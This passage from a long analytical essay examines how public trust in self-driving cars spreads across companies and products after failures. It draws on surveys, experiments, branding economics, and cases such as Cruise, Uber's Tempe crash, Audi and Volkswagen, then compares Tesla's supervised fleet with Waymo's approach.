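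The researchers then paid 911 people to predict how the chatbot would do. These people expected it to do worse on problems that humans find harder, and they lowered their expectations more when they saw it fail an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. This made their predictions worse, because a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict how well the chatbot would do on it.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with 905 parents and expectant parents, using real exchanges with a parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some were sillier than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy, for example, might get advice on where to install one or, in the sillier case, a discussion of baby food. Trust fell 75 per cent further among parents who saw the sillier answers. Offered a link to either the chatbot or articles, 39 per cent of that group chose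 the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Only 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second went on to use it, or roughly six people and fifteen, so the evidence of a lasting change in behaviour is weak.

A later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same pattern. In it, 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with errors in one, three or five of them. The errors were in the simplest diagrams for some participants and in the most complex for others. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were in simple diagrams and 25 when they were in complex ones, a difference that chance could explain.

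Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate odd errors if the pattern is easy to learn. For example, a user can learn that a tool fails on simple diagrams and avoid using it for them. But a bystander can't learn the pattern of a robotaxi's failures from one news report. Dreyfuss and Raux's result is therefore more likely to describe how people react to a strange crash, although neither experiment involved driving.

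The two experiments measured trust in the tool that failed, so they indicate how much blame a failure attracts but not how much of it spreads to other companies. The obvious case to consider is the crash of October 2023, when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then tried to pull over with the person underneath. Most drivers would have known they had hit someone and would not have tried to pull over, so the car seemed to lack basic sense. The crash was strong evidence of a dangerous gap in Cruise's software, but weak evidence about how often Cruise's cars crashed and even weaker evidence about how often Waymo's did.

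### When a scandal hurts rivals and when it helps them

Marketing researchers were studying how scandals spread between brands well before robotaxis were available to the public. Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout showed in 2006 that a scandal at one brand is more likely to lower opinion of the whole category when the brand is typical of that category, or when the scandal involves something people associate with the category. Longoni and colleagues give the example of a scandal over Burger King's hamburger meat that lowers opinion of Wendy's. A scandal does more harm to rivals that resemble the offending brand.

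Roehm and Tybout also tested whether rivals should deny having the same problem. Denial helped when people already suspected the rival but backfired when they didn't, presumably because it made them suspicious. A robotaxi company therefore has to judge how far suspicion has spread before it says anything, and it may have only a day or two to do so.

By these criteria, Waymo was vulnerable to a loss of trust when Cruise failed. Both companies ran driverless cars with lidar on the same streets of San Francisco, and most of what Americans knew about robotaxis concerned the two of them. A company selling driver assistance was less vulnerable.

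Trust in other companies may also depend on whether people blame the software or the company. Longoni and colleagues told 299 people about mistakes in unemployment benefits and varied who had made them. Participants expected another algorithm to fail more (5.14 out of 7) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). People could blame a robotaxi failure on either the algorithm or the brand. On this evidence, Cruise's crash should have damaged trust in Waymo more than Cruise's failure to tell officials about the dragging, because people would blame the omission on Cruise's managers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

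A company can gain customers from a rival's crash even if the crash lowers trust in the whole industry. Suppose two robotaxi companies have 500 regular riders each, and after a crash at one of them a fifth of all riders give up robotaxis. The company that crashed has 400 left. If half of those switch, its rival ends up with 400 + 200 = 600 riders, 100 more than before. More generally, if a share d of all riders give up, the rival gains whenever the share of the crashed company's remaining riders who switch is greater than

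d ÷ (1 − d) × (rival's riders ÷ crashed company's riders)

In this invented case the threshold is 25 per cent. If the rival had 100 riders and the failing company had 900, it would be under 3 per cent. If the rival had 900 and the failing company 100, it would be 225 per cent, which is impossible, so the rival would lose riders. Waymo now has far more riders than any American competitor, so it would gain few from a competitor's failure and could lose many if the failure put people off robotaxis.

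Evidence from ordinary cars suggests that harm to rivals is common. Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis (2016) followed online comments about 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls. Negative comments about one model led to more negative comments about others, including rival brands' models of the same type. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and stronger from a dominant brand to a lesser one than the reverse. It extended to sales and share prices. Advertisements apologising for a recall did further harm to both the brand and its rivals.

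Borah and Tellis inferred these links by checking whether complaints about one car predicted later complaints about another. A television report on car safety in general could produce some of the same pattern. Recalled cars may also share parts with their rivals, which would justify some of the suspicion. If the difference between dominant and lesser brands holds for robotaxis, a failure at Waymo, whose cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, would harm Zoox more than a failure at Zoox would harm Waymo.

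### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, according to F&I and Showroom's *AAA* (2018). Uber was testing the car with a human operator in the driver's seat. Five days later, a Tesla Model X running Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died.

AAA, the American motoring organisation, surveyed 1,014 adults by phone in the first week of April, according to Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. In AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018), 73 per cent of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63 per cent in late 2017. Among millennials the share rose from 49 to 64 per cent, the largest increase of any generation. Nearly two-thirds of adults said they would feel less safe sharing a road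 with a self-driving vehicle while cycling or while walking, as Herzberg was with her bicycle.

With samples of about a thousand, chance would rarely produce a ten-point change, so opinion almost certainly moved. The survey doesn't measure how much of the change was due to Uber. Fox Business' *Drivers quickly losing trust in self-driving cars after incidents* also mentions Tesla, and both fatal crashes had been in the news by the time AAA started phoning. The 2018 rise in fear of driverless cars coincided with failures of cars that weren't driverless in the sense AAA asked about, since a human was supposed to be watching the road in each. In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people judged a second algorithm less harshly when it had a human in charge.

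How much of that fear was justified depends on what went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its software was driving, and the operator had been watching a show on her phone. The software fault and the disabled emergency braking were specific to Uber, but other companies also relied on operators to stay alert through hours of uneventful testing and had reason to worry about that.

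After the crash, Uber stopped its road tests everywhere. Toyota paused its tests on American public roads, saying that the crash might upset its test drivers. Nvidia, a chipmaker that supplied Uber, also paused its tests. Boston asked the start-up nuTonomy to stop testing for a while, though the company's cars had nothing to do with the crash. Waymo kept testing, and within a week its chief executive, John Krafcik, said publicly that its technology would have handled the situation. By Roehm and Tybout's reasoning, this was a good time for a denial, since most people must already have been wondering whether other companies' cars were safe.

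Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing on 26 March but let other companies continue. Waymo began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix that December. Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh the same month but sold its self-driving business two years later. Officials in Boston saw the crash as a reason for caution about every company, while officials in Arizona, where it happened, treated it as a problem specific to Uber.

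### How long the fear lasted

AAA has surveyed drivers about self-driving vehicles many times. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, gives the figures from before the Tempe crash. The 2019 figures come from AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, the 2021 to 2024 figures from Teslarati (2024), and the 2025 figures from F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

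| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | A year before Tempe |
| December 2017 | 63% | Three months before Tempe |
| April 2018 | 73% | Two to three weeks after Tempe |
| 2019 | 71% | About a year after Tempe |
| 2021 | 54% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | Before Cruise's crash |
| 2024 | 66% | First survey after Cruise's crash |
| January 2025 | 61% | Just after General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis |

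Fear was lower just after Herzberg's death than in early 2017. It fell 15 points by December 2017, then rose ten points by April. The crash may have reversed two-thirds of the fall. But the December figure is out of line with the rest of the first four, and if something about that survey made it unusually low, part of the April rise was a return to normal. If the fall was real and would have continued, the crash did more harm than the ten-point rise suggests. One earlier survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

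The rise had hardly faded a year later. Laboratory experiments that last a few minutes can't show this kind of persistence, but the persistence doesn't prove that people were still thinking about Tempe. AAA also blamed high-profile crashes for the 2019 figure, and any new incident could have kept the fear going. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022), which reports a separate annual survey, found only marginal changes in attitudes between 2018 and 2020. The foundation usually surveys people in the summer, so it probably missed the initial shock, but it should have picked up any large recovery afterward.

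The share of drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles fell to 54 per cent in 2021, but that figure alone does not show whether trust recovered. In April 2018, after the Tempe crash, 20 per cent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7 per cent were unsure. In 2024, only 9 per cent would trust one, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, and 25 per cent were unsure, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). Fear was seven points lower than in April 2018, but trust was less than half as common. AAA may have made "unsure" easier to choose in the later surveys, so comparisons across the whole series are shaky whichever share one uses.

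The largest recent jump in the table, from 55 to 68 per cent, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before Cruise's crash in October 2023, so the crash can't have caused it.

### After Cruise

The share of people afraid of self-driving vehicles went from 68 to 66 per cent after Cruise's crash, a change well within sampling error, so the surveys don't show that one robotaxi company's failure made people more afraid of all of them. The crash may have added nothing to the fears of people who were already afraid. It was also less deadly than the Tempe crash, and it happened months before AAA's survey, which could have missed a brief reaction. Without the crash, fear might have fallen further. By January 2025, the share who were afraid had dropped to 61 per cent, and the share who would trust a self-driving vehicle had risen to 13 per cent.

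In San Francisco, where people had the most reason to hold Cruise's crash against Waymo, support for driverless passenger service was 23 points higher in July 2025 than in the month before the crash. Support may have dipped in between, but any local spillover from Cruise was too weak or too brief to stop opinion from improving while Waymo's cars kept running.

California's regulators also treated the two companies differently, suspending Cruise's permits and leaving Waymo's in place. Waymo then asked the Public Utilities Commission for permission to expand into Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Local governments objected, and the commission took extra time to review the request, but it approved the expansion in March 2024, five months after the crash. In June Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone. San Francisco had meanwhile sued the commission over its August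 2023 decision to let both companies charge for rides at any hour. The city had opposed that decision before the crash, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that Cruise's crash turned officials against Waymo.

Cruise's failure probably helped Waymo commercially. It left Waymo as the only company offering driverless rides across San Francisco, so Cruise's riders had to switch to Waymo or stop riding in driverless cars. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in August 2023 to more than 100,000 a week in August 2024. Waymo was also adding cars and territory during that time, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from Cruise's absence.

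Other companies had less to gain because few of them were ready to carry passengers. General Motors cited growing competition, mainly from Waymo, when it decided to stop funding Cruise. Investors and car makers could still read that decision as a judgment on the whole robotaxi business.

### What people distrust

Officials had reason to treat the companies separately, because each had its own permits, crash reports and dealings with regulators. In Longoni and colleagues' experiment, participants who learned that the algorithms had little in common stopped blaming them as a group. Regulators already have that kind of knowledge, unlike someone who has only seen a video of a crash.

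The public also distinguishes between kinds of automation. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined over that period, while comfort with fully automated subways and trains grew. The experiment with Ezal suggested that blame might spread to all AIs, but if distrust of self-driving cars has spread to self-driving trains, something else has more than offset it. Trains may seem different because they run on tracks, and people may not think of their software as AI.

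Drivers in the same survey also came to prefer driver assistance, trust it more and think it safer, even though Teslas running Autopilot had fatal crashes during those years. This fits the finding that human oversight stops blame from spreading. Familiarity is another possible reason, because many more people now own cars that help with steering than have ridden in a robotaxi. The survey covered only licensed drivers who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation, and people who know less about it may not draw the same distinctions.

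The national surveys don't measure whether the public distinguishes between robotaxi companies. AAA asks about riding in "a self-driving vehicle" without naming a maker, so someone who would happily take a Waymo but is afraid of a Tesla, or the reverse, cannot answer accurately.

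## How a brand carries trust between its own products

Tesla sells cars, driver assistance and robotaxi rides under one name, so a failure in any of them could reduce sales of the others. Economists have argued that this risk gives buyers a reason to trust the company's next product, because a company with a lot to lose should hesitate to put its name on a bad one.

### The name as a bond

Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, analysed a company that has an established product and is about to launch a new one. The new product is an experience good, meaning that buyers can judge it only by using it. If they find it poor, they may decide that the old product is poor too. The company's reputation therefore works like a bond that it forfeits if it has misled people. A company that knows its new product is bad would do better to sell it under another name,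 so buyers can take the familiar name as a sign that the company expects the product to work.

A simplified version shows what this depends on. Let V be the profit the company expects from its old products, and G the extra profit from selling the new one under the old name. Let p be the chance that buyers notice when a product is bad, and s the share of V that they take away if they do. The company will keep its name off a bad product only if

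p × s × V > G

Suppose a company's brand is worth $100 million, and putting the brand name on a bad product would earn an extra $10 million. If buyers have a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the product is bad, and the brand loses 40 per cent of its value when they do, the expected loss is $20 million, so the company sells the product under a different name. If the chance of noticing is only 20 per cent, the expected loss is $8 million, so the company puts the brand name on good and bad products alike, and buyers can't use the name to judge quality.

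Buyers can also wrongly judge a good product to be bad. If the chance of that were 30 per cent, a company with a good product would expect to lose $12 million by using its name, so it would leave the name off, as it would with a bad product. For the name to signal quality, buyers have to judge most bad products and most good ones correctly.

People have trouble judging self-driving fleets accurately, because crashes are too rare to reveal a poor fleet quickly, and a video of one strange crash can turn people against a good fleet.

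Buyers also have to connect the products. Erdem and Sun (2002), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Spillover Effects of Advertising and Sales Promotions*, note that a shared name can work as a signal only if experience with one product changes people's opinion of the other. In supermarket purchase records, they found that using a brand's toothpaste or seeing it advertised affected whether people bought its toothbrushes, and vice versa.

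*Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) found that a shared name makes a company build better products only if the chance of buyers detecting poor quality is neither very low nor very high. If buyers almost never notice, cutting corners is profitable under any name, and if they nearly always notice, the company has to make good products whatever it calls them. In a later version of Hakenes and Peitz's model, the company may still choose low quality some of the time, even in the middle range.

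Economists still disagree about how often the signal works. In 2012 Sridhar Moorthy assumed that launching a product under an existing name is cheaper than building a new one, as most marketing managers believe. He found that the name could then signal quality only in narrow circumstances, because a company with a bad product also wants to save money. Wernerfelt (2012), in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality*, replied that sharing a name has hidden drawbacks, since it exposes the old product to more risk and gives the company less freedom to set its prices. He also accepted that researchers needed to do more work to establish that companies use brands to signal quality.

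Moorthy's objection seems strong in Tesla's case. Tesla had sold driver-assistance software under its own name for years, so launching a taxi service built on similar software under another name would have looked odd. The name Tesla Robotaxi is therefore weak evidence of how confident the company was in the cars.

Other companies have given their robotaxis a separate name. General Motors ran its service as Cruise, and Alphabet runs its own as Waymo rather than Google. A separate name probably protects the parent if something goes wrong, but by Wernerfelt's reasoning it also reassures riders less, because the parent has put less of its reputation at risk.

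### Which products people connect

Aaker and Keller (1990), in *Consumer Evaluations of Brand Extensions*, asked people about 20 hypothetical products from six well-known brands. A high opinion of the brand helped the new product when people also saw some fit between it and the brand's existing product. They might see a fit if they would use the two together, if one could replace the other, or if the skills for making one would help in making the other.

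By that last test, driver assistance and robotaxis fit very well. Someone whose Tesla steers itself down the freeway can easily believe that Tesla could make a car that needs no driver. But the hard part is doing without the human who catches the software's mistakes, and a driver who seldom has to step in may not think of that as a different skill. People therefore see a closer fit than an engineer would.

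Keller and Sood's *Brand Equity Dilution*, a review of research on failed launches, reports that studies usually find a failure hurts the parent brand mainly when the products are alike. In one study it describes, people thought less of a health and beauty brand after hearing that it might sell a poor product in a similar category, such as shampoo, but hearing about a poor facial tissue made no difference. A robotaxi is much more like a car than a humanoid robot is, so a bad robotaxi is more likely to hurt Tesla's car business than a bad humanoid robot would be.

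A shared brand name can connect products even if they don't share technology. Thal (2007), in *On the Signaling and Feedback Effects of Umbrella Branding*, showed in a model that a company's choice to sell two products under one name can itself lead buyers to expect similar quality from both.

### The Audi 5000

Audi's case is the closest precedent for a car company. In the 1980s, drivers reported that the Audi 5000, a large saloon, had accelerated on its own. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that campaigned on the issue, says in *Audi Sudden Acceleration* that complaints Audi handed over in January 1987 brought the total to more than 1,600 accidents and 400 injuries.

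Sullivan (1990), in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, developed a method for measuring how news about one product affects demand for others with the same name. Using it, she found that the Audi 5000's problems had harmed demand for other Audis. Good news also spread to Jaguar's other cars, which benefited when the company brought out its first major new model in 17 years.

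Dealers had already noticed the effect. In December 1986 a sales manager in Arlington, Virginia, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that customers wouldn't look at the Audi 5000 but still came in for the smaller 4000 and the Quattro. He also said the publicity was hurting all Audi sales, and called his dealership a victim of "a wide sweep with a tar brush".

Keller and Sood report that the damage from the Audi 5000 spread more to the Audi 4000 than to the Quattro, which researchers attribute to Audi's different branding and marketing of the Quattro. That explanation is plausible, since 4000 and 5000 sound like two sizes of the same car. But some 4000s also had the same five-cylinder engine as the 5000. In May 1987 Audi agreed to recall 25,000 cars with that engine, including some 4000s, to replace a faulty part that controlled the idling speed. Buyers therefore had some technical reason to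 avoid a 4000, even if few of them knew it.

The main charge against Audi was mostly a false alarm. In 1989 NHTSA concluded that drivers had probably been pressing the wrong pedal. The Truth About Cars' *The Best Of TTAC* (2010), which is firmly on Audi's side, calls this a full exoneration. It also says that a television report showed an Audi 5000 lurching forward with nobody touching the accelerator, after an expert witness had drilled a hole in the transmission and connected it to a canister of compressed air. As with the train crash staged in 1984, viewers could not see how the organisers had arranged the display.

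### Volkswagen's petrol cars

A later scandal allows a more precise estimate. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars from 2009 to 2015 with software that detected emissions tests and cheated on them. In *Product-Harm Crises and Spillover Effects*, Che, Katayama and Lee (2023) studied how the prices of Volkswagens without the software changed after the announcement.

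The study used 49,497 sales on eBay's American car site between November 2014 and August 2016. In an eBay auction the highest bidder pays roughly what the second-highest was willing to pay, so the final price is a good guide to how much people value the car. In a difference-in-differences comparison with other makes, estimated prices fell by about 14 per cent for 2000 to 2008 Volkswagen diesels and about 9 per cent for the company's petrol cars. A 9 per cent fall is about $830 on a car at the sample's average price of $9,235. The number of bidders and the number of cars for sale hardly changed, so the most likely explanation is that people were willing to pay less.

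Petrol cars can't have cheated on a diesel test, and the agency had named the models involved. Their 9 per cent loss must therefore reflect how buyers saw the company, or how they expected others to see it when they came to sell the car. The older diesels lost five percentage points more, perhaps because they seemed more like the cars that had cheated.

Some of this distrust was reasonable. Volkswagen had deliberately hidden the software, and in 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges. A company that deceives one regulator may have deceived others. But the announcement did not change how well a used petrol Volkswagen drove.

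Ordinary recalls have less consistent effects. Che and colleagues cite two studies from the 1980s that found no significant effect of American car recalls on other models of the same brand, and one from 2015 that did. Toy recalls didn't drive buyers away from the same makers' other types of toys. Most recalls get little publicity, so buyers may not have noticed them. A robotaxi company that updates its software after a minor fault is in a similar position. If it misstated its mileage or hid a crash, its position would be closer to Volkswagen's, and distrust could spread to products that had nothing wrong with them.

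### Several automated aids in one machine

People also carry trust between parts of the same machine. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have two theories about how people trust several automated aids. Under component-specific trust, people rely on each aid according to its own record. Under system-wide trust, they treat the aids as one system, so a fault in one lowers their trust in all of them.

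Keller and Rice tested the two theories in 2010 (this Keller is not the marketing scholar). In a simulated flight task, people tracked a moving target while monitoring several gauges with the help of automated aids. Some aids were perfectly reliable and others made mistakes. The results fitted system-wide trust better, because people treated a perfect aid in much the same way as an unreliable one.

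Trusting two products equally when one is more reliable can cause two mistakes at once. Suppose one aid is always right and another is right 70 per cent of the time, and a person treats both as 85 per cent reliable. They will waste effort checking the perfect aid and won't check the weaker one enough. For a driver, the second mistake is more dangerous. A Tesla owner who has watched the software hold its lane for thousands of miles may supervise it too little at a junction with an unusual layout.

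The aids in the experiment were part of one task, so participants could naturally see them as a system. Driver assistance is similar, because the driver buys steering, lane changes and traffic-light handling as one package. A privately owned Tesla and a Tesla taxi are less obviously one system, and the experiment doesn't show whether a driver whose own car brakes for no reason would trust the taxi less. That would probably depend on whether the driver thought the two ran the same software.

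### Trusting the maker and trusting the machine

Someone deciding whether to ride in a new driverless car might start from their opinion of the company or of the technology. In *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Renner, Lins and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Americans online and kept 379 responses. Each person named a car maker and an AI company they knew and trusted, then rated both companies and their technology. They then imagined that an employer had offered them a self-driving company car built by the two companies together.

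Trust in the familiar companies and technologies carried over to the imaginary car, even after the researchers accounted for how trusting each person was in general. In *Understanding the Necessary Conditions of Multi-Source Trust Transfer in Artificial Intelligence*, the same team used the answers to examine which kinds of trust people needed in order to trust the car.

Suppose a chart plots each person's trust in the car maker along the bottom and their trust in the self-driving car's provider up the side. If trust in the car maker is necessary, the top left corner will be empty, because nobody who distrusts the maker will have much trust in the new provider. The researchers measured the empty corner as a fraction of the area in which answers fell, and called a condition necessary only if that fraction was at least 0.1.

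| Existing trust | Trust it carried over to | Average effect | Size of empty corner | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car maker | The self-driving car's provider | 0.27 | 0.29 | Yes |
| In the AI company | The self-driving car's provider | 0.35 | 0.03 | No |
| In ordinary car technology | The self-driving technology | 0.29 | 0.26 | Yes |
| In AI technology | The self-driving technology | 0.26 | 0.12 | Yes |

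Trust in the AI company had the largest average effect on trust in the new provider, but it wasn't necessary. People without it could still trust the new provider if they trusted the car maker enough. To reach 60 per cent of the maximum trust in the new provider, a person needed at least 36 per cent trust in the car maker but no minimum level of trust in the AI company.

The researchers had asked everyone to choose companies they already trusted, so few people are likely to have had low trust in their car maker, which may be part of why the corner was empty. The finding also fits poorly with what has happened since, because Waymo doesn't build its own cars and few of its riders are likely to have chosen it for the company that does.

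A company's reputation also matters less than the risks and benefits people see in the car. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), trust in technology companies ranked eighth among the predictors of trust in self-driving cars and trust in car makers ranked tenth, both below beliefs about the cars' risks and benefits.

For the master's thesis *Performance Expectations of Branded Autonomous Vehicles*, Celmer (2018) asked 99 Americans to imagine riding in a driverless car as a pedestrian crossed in front of it. They ranked 12 car brands by how safely they thought each one's car would behave. Brands that people associated with words such as "trustworthy" and "integrity" tended to rank higher. The study covered only 12 brands and the same people gave both sets of answers, so it shows that the two opinions go together but not which leads to the other.

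People's reasons differed by brand. Of the 15 who put Volvo first, 14 mentioned its reputation for safety, which it had earned with cars that people drive themselves. Ten of the 13 who chose Mercedes mentioned quality or luxury, which is weak evidence of whether a car will stop for a pedestrian. Volkswagen, three years after the diesel scandal, was the brand most closely linked to words such as "deceptive", and nobody put it first.

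Opinion was most divided on Tesla. Of the 99 people, 37 ranked it first, far more than for any other brand, mostly because they thought it was innovative or had been the first to succeed with the technology. The other 62 ranked it about seventh on average, so even then its name was an advantage with only some people.

In early 2021 that advantage still looked large. Researchers writing in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, found that Tesla's brand reduced the perceived risk of a driverless car four times as much as Ford's did. They also told 575 people that Toyota ranked either second or sixth in an invented list of innovative car makers. Those told it ranked second thought a driverless Toyota less risky and were keener to buy one, though they had learned nothing about how it drove.

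### Tesla's name since 2025

By 2025 Tesla's name seemed to be hurting the company more than helping it. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed Americans about Tesla several times. Its net score is the share of favourable answers minus the share of unfavourable ones.

| Poll | Opinion of Tesla | Opinion of self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Net view −7 | |
| Mid-2025 | Net view −13; net trust −8 | 55% wanted Full Self-Driving made illegal; 53% wanted robotaxis outlawed |
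| August 2025 | About a third less likely to buy a Tesla because of Full Self-Driving | About half wanted it made illegal; about 70% would not ride in a robotaxi |
| January 2026 | Last among electric-car brands on trust and favourability | |

The April figures come from Electrek, the mid-2025 ones from Gizmodo's *Tesla Is the Least Trusted EV in the U.S., Survey Finds*, and the August ones from Molla's *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (2025). Electric & Hybrid Vehicle Technology International, a trade magazine, reported the January poll.

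The August poll is the most direct evidence that opinion of the software affects sales of the car. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025), the software put people off buying a Tesla twice as often as it attracted them. If a third were less likely to buy one, then about a sixth were more likely and half were unaffected. Some of that third would never have bought a Tesla anyway, so the effect on sales must be smaller than the poll suggests.

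The wish to ban Full Self-Driving is weaker evidence about Tesla, because people felt much the same about other companies' products. In mid-2025 the share who wanted to ban it was only two points higher than the share who wanted to ban robotaxis. Auto Service World's *Consumers cool on autonomous vehicles* reports that 45 per cent wanted to ban autonomous taxis in another of these polls. Most of the hostility was therefore probably towards self-driving in general.

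The comparison may still hide a penalty for Tesla. Its software is driver assistance, and people usually object less to a machine with a human in charge, but here they objected at least as much. Perhaps the words "Full Self-Driving" led them to think that no human was involved, or perhaps dislike of Tesla cancelled out the benefit of having a driver.

Elon Musk's politics are the obvious rival explanation for Tesla's falling reputation. Tesla ranked eighth of 100 companies in the Axios Harris reputation poll in 2021, 63rd in 2024 and 95th in 2025, and Fortune (2025) links the fall to Musk's move into partisan politics, starting with his purchase of Twitter. The timing supports this. Electrek noted in April 2025 that much of the decline had come in the previous six months, when Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump and then working in his administration. Tesla's robotaxis didn't start carrying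 passengers until June, so they can't have caused that part of the decline.

The further fall by the middle of the year is harder to explain. Musk quarrelled publicly with Trump in June, the same month as the robotaxi launch in Austin. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Is Circling The Drain, Thanks To Stupid Elon Tricks* (2025) quotes the pollsters as saying that both Republicans and Democrats now viewed the brand negatively. Musk offending each party in turn would explain this, but so could a badly received launch.

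Tesla's reputation collapsed between 2021 and 2025, even though its software almost certainly drove better by the end of that period, so people weren't mainly judging how well the cars drove. They may have been judging Musk or Tesla's record of keeping its word. In the January 2026 poll, respondents said that both political donations and unkept promises about self-driving made them less likely to buy a Tesla. But someone who dislikes Musk may readily agree with both complaints, so the answers don't show how much each one matters.

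The January poll also suggests that opinion of Tesla had stopped falling. Among people with strong views of the company, the balance was −16 in mid-2025 and −14 in January. Tesla expanded its robotaxi service in the meantime, but this didn't noticeably improve or worsen its reputation.

An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would describe the same driver-assistance system to everyone, telling a random third that Tesla makes it, another third that Ford does, and the rest nothing about the maker. If the Tesla label lowered trust by ten points, and eight of those points were due to Musk's politics, better crash figures would do little to restore trust.

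Musk's unpopularity also makes Tesla's name worth less as a bond. In the invented example above, a company with $100 million at stake expected to lose $20 million by putting its name on a bad product. If politics had already driven away enough customers to cut the $100 million to $40 million, the expected loss would be $8 million, less than the $10 million it stood to gain. Tesla still sells many cars and has plenty to lose, but each customer who leaves because of Musk gives it slightly less reason to protect its name by keeping its robotaxis safe.

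## From driver assistance to robotaxis and humanoid robots

Tesla says its driver assistance, robotaxis and humanoid robot all rely on the same technology. That would be a stronger link than a shared brand name, which only suggests that products have something in common. If so, one product's success is evidence about the others, even for someone who doesn't know the brand.

### The supervised fleet

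Tesla's case starts with the size of its fleet. Drivers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had covered more than six billion miles by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The total reached 8.2 billion by the following February, about 30 times the driverless distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. The software had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026).

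Such a fleet often encounters rare situations. An event that happens once in ten million miles would have happened about 820 times in Tesla's 8.2 billion miles and about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million. Tesla can use the recordings to train its software.

The company also says its products share that software. On the July 2026 earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy told investors that "the same V15 models that power the Model Y" would work on the Cybercab (Tesla, 2026). V15 is the latest version of the driving software.

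Tesla's robotaxis and its customers' cars run roughly the same software, but with some large differences. In July the robotaxis were running early builds of V15, with about 40 per cent of the planned improvements. Meanwhile, owners of cars with Tesla's older AI3 computer were getting a "lite" edition of version 14, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Much of the supervised record therefore comes from older software, and some of it from computers that may never run a driverless version. In October Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars the following year but skipped a shareholder's question about upgrading the older computers, according to Lambert's (2026) *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

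### Waymo's "false summit"

Waymo responded in August 2026 with *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. In the last lesson, it describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit", a climber's term for a peak that looks like the top until one reaches it. Waymo argues that a driverless system has to be purpose-built, tested on closed courses and then hardened by driving with no human in the car. Waymo doesn't name Tesla, but several of the lessons are hard to read as anything but a rebuke to the company, which is how Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets them.

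Part of the argument is about rare events. Dmitri Dolgov, now one of Waymo's two chief executives, made this point in an earlier talk summarised by the data company Scale AI. A driver-assistance system is much simpler to build because it can concentrate on ordinary driving and leave unusual cases to the human. On this view, a system that is very good at ordinary driving may still be far from ready to work alone.

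In Tesla's end-to-end software, one network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Waymo says such a network is hard to inspect, so its own cars have a separate system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. They also carry lidar and radar, and use detailed maps. If Waymo is right that a driverless car needs these things, more supervised miles in a camera-only car would not make up for not having them.

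Waymo has a commercial interest in the standards it recommends. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that they would favour a company with 15 years of testing behind it, and adds that rapid progress in AI could still prove there is a faster way. Waymo did try the other approach in 2013, when it was still a Google project. It let employees use a driver-assistance system on freeways, then gave up on the idea after filming some of them asleep or on their phones. That was a good reason to worry about the drivers, but it had little to do with whether the software could improve.

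Events since August have weakened the strongest version of Waymo's claim. By 18 October, Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis had driven about 3.1 million miles with no reported injuries, eight times the distance Tesla had announced in July. A company can evidently turn a driver-assistance system into one that drives alone in some American cities. It is still unclear whether it can do so safely on Waymo's scale, since Waymo's cars drive more than 3.1 million miles in a week.

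Tesla also took an intermediate step between customers' cars and robotaxis with empty front seats. It put safety monitors in its Austin robotaxis for about the first six months, much as Waymo had used test drivers before 2020. Both companies evidently thought supervised miles were useful but not enough.

### What supervised miles leave out

In a supervised car, a crash happens when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the human fails to catch it:

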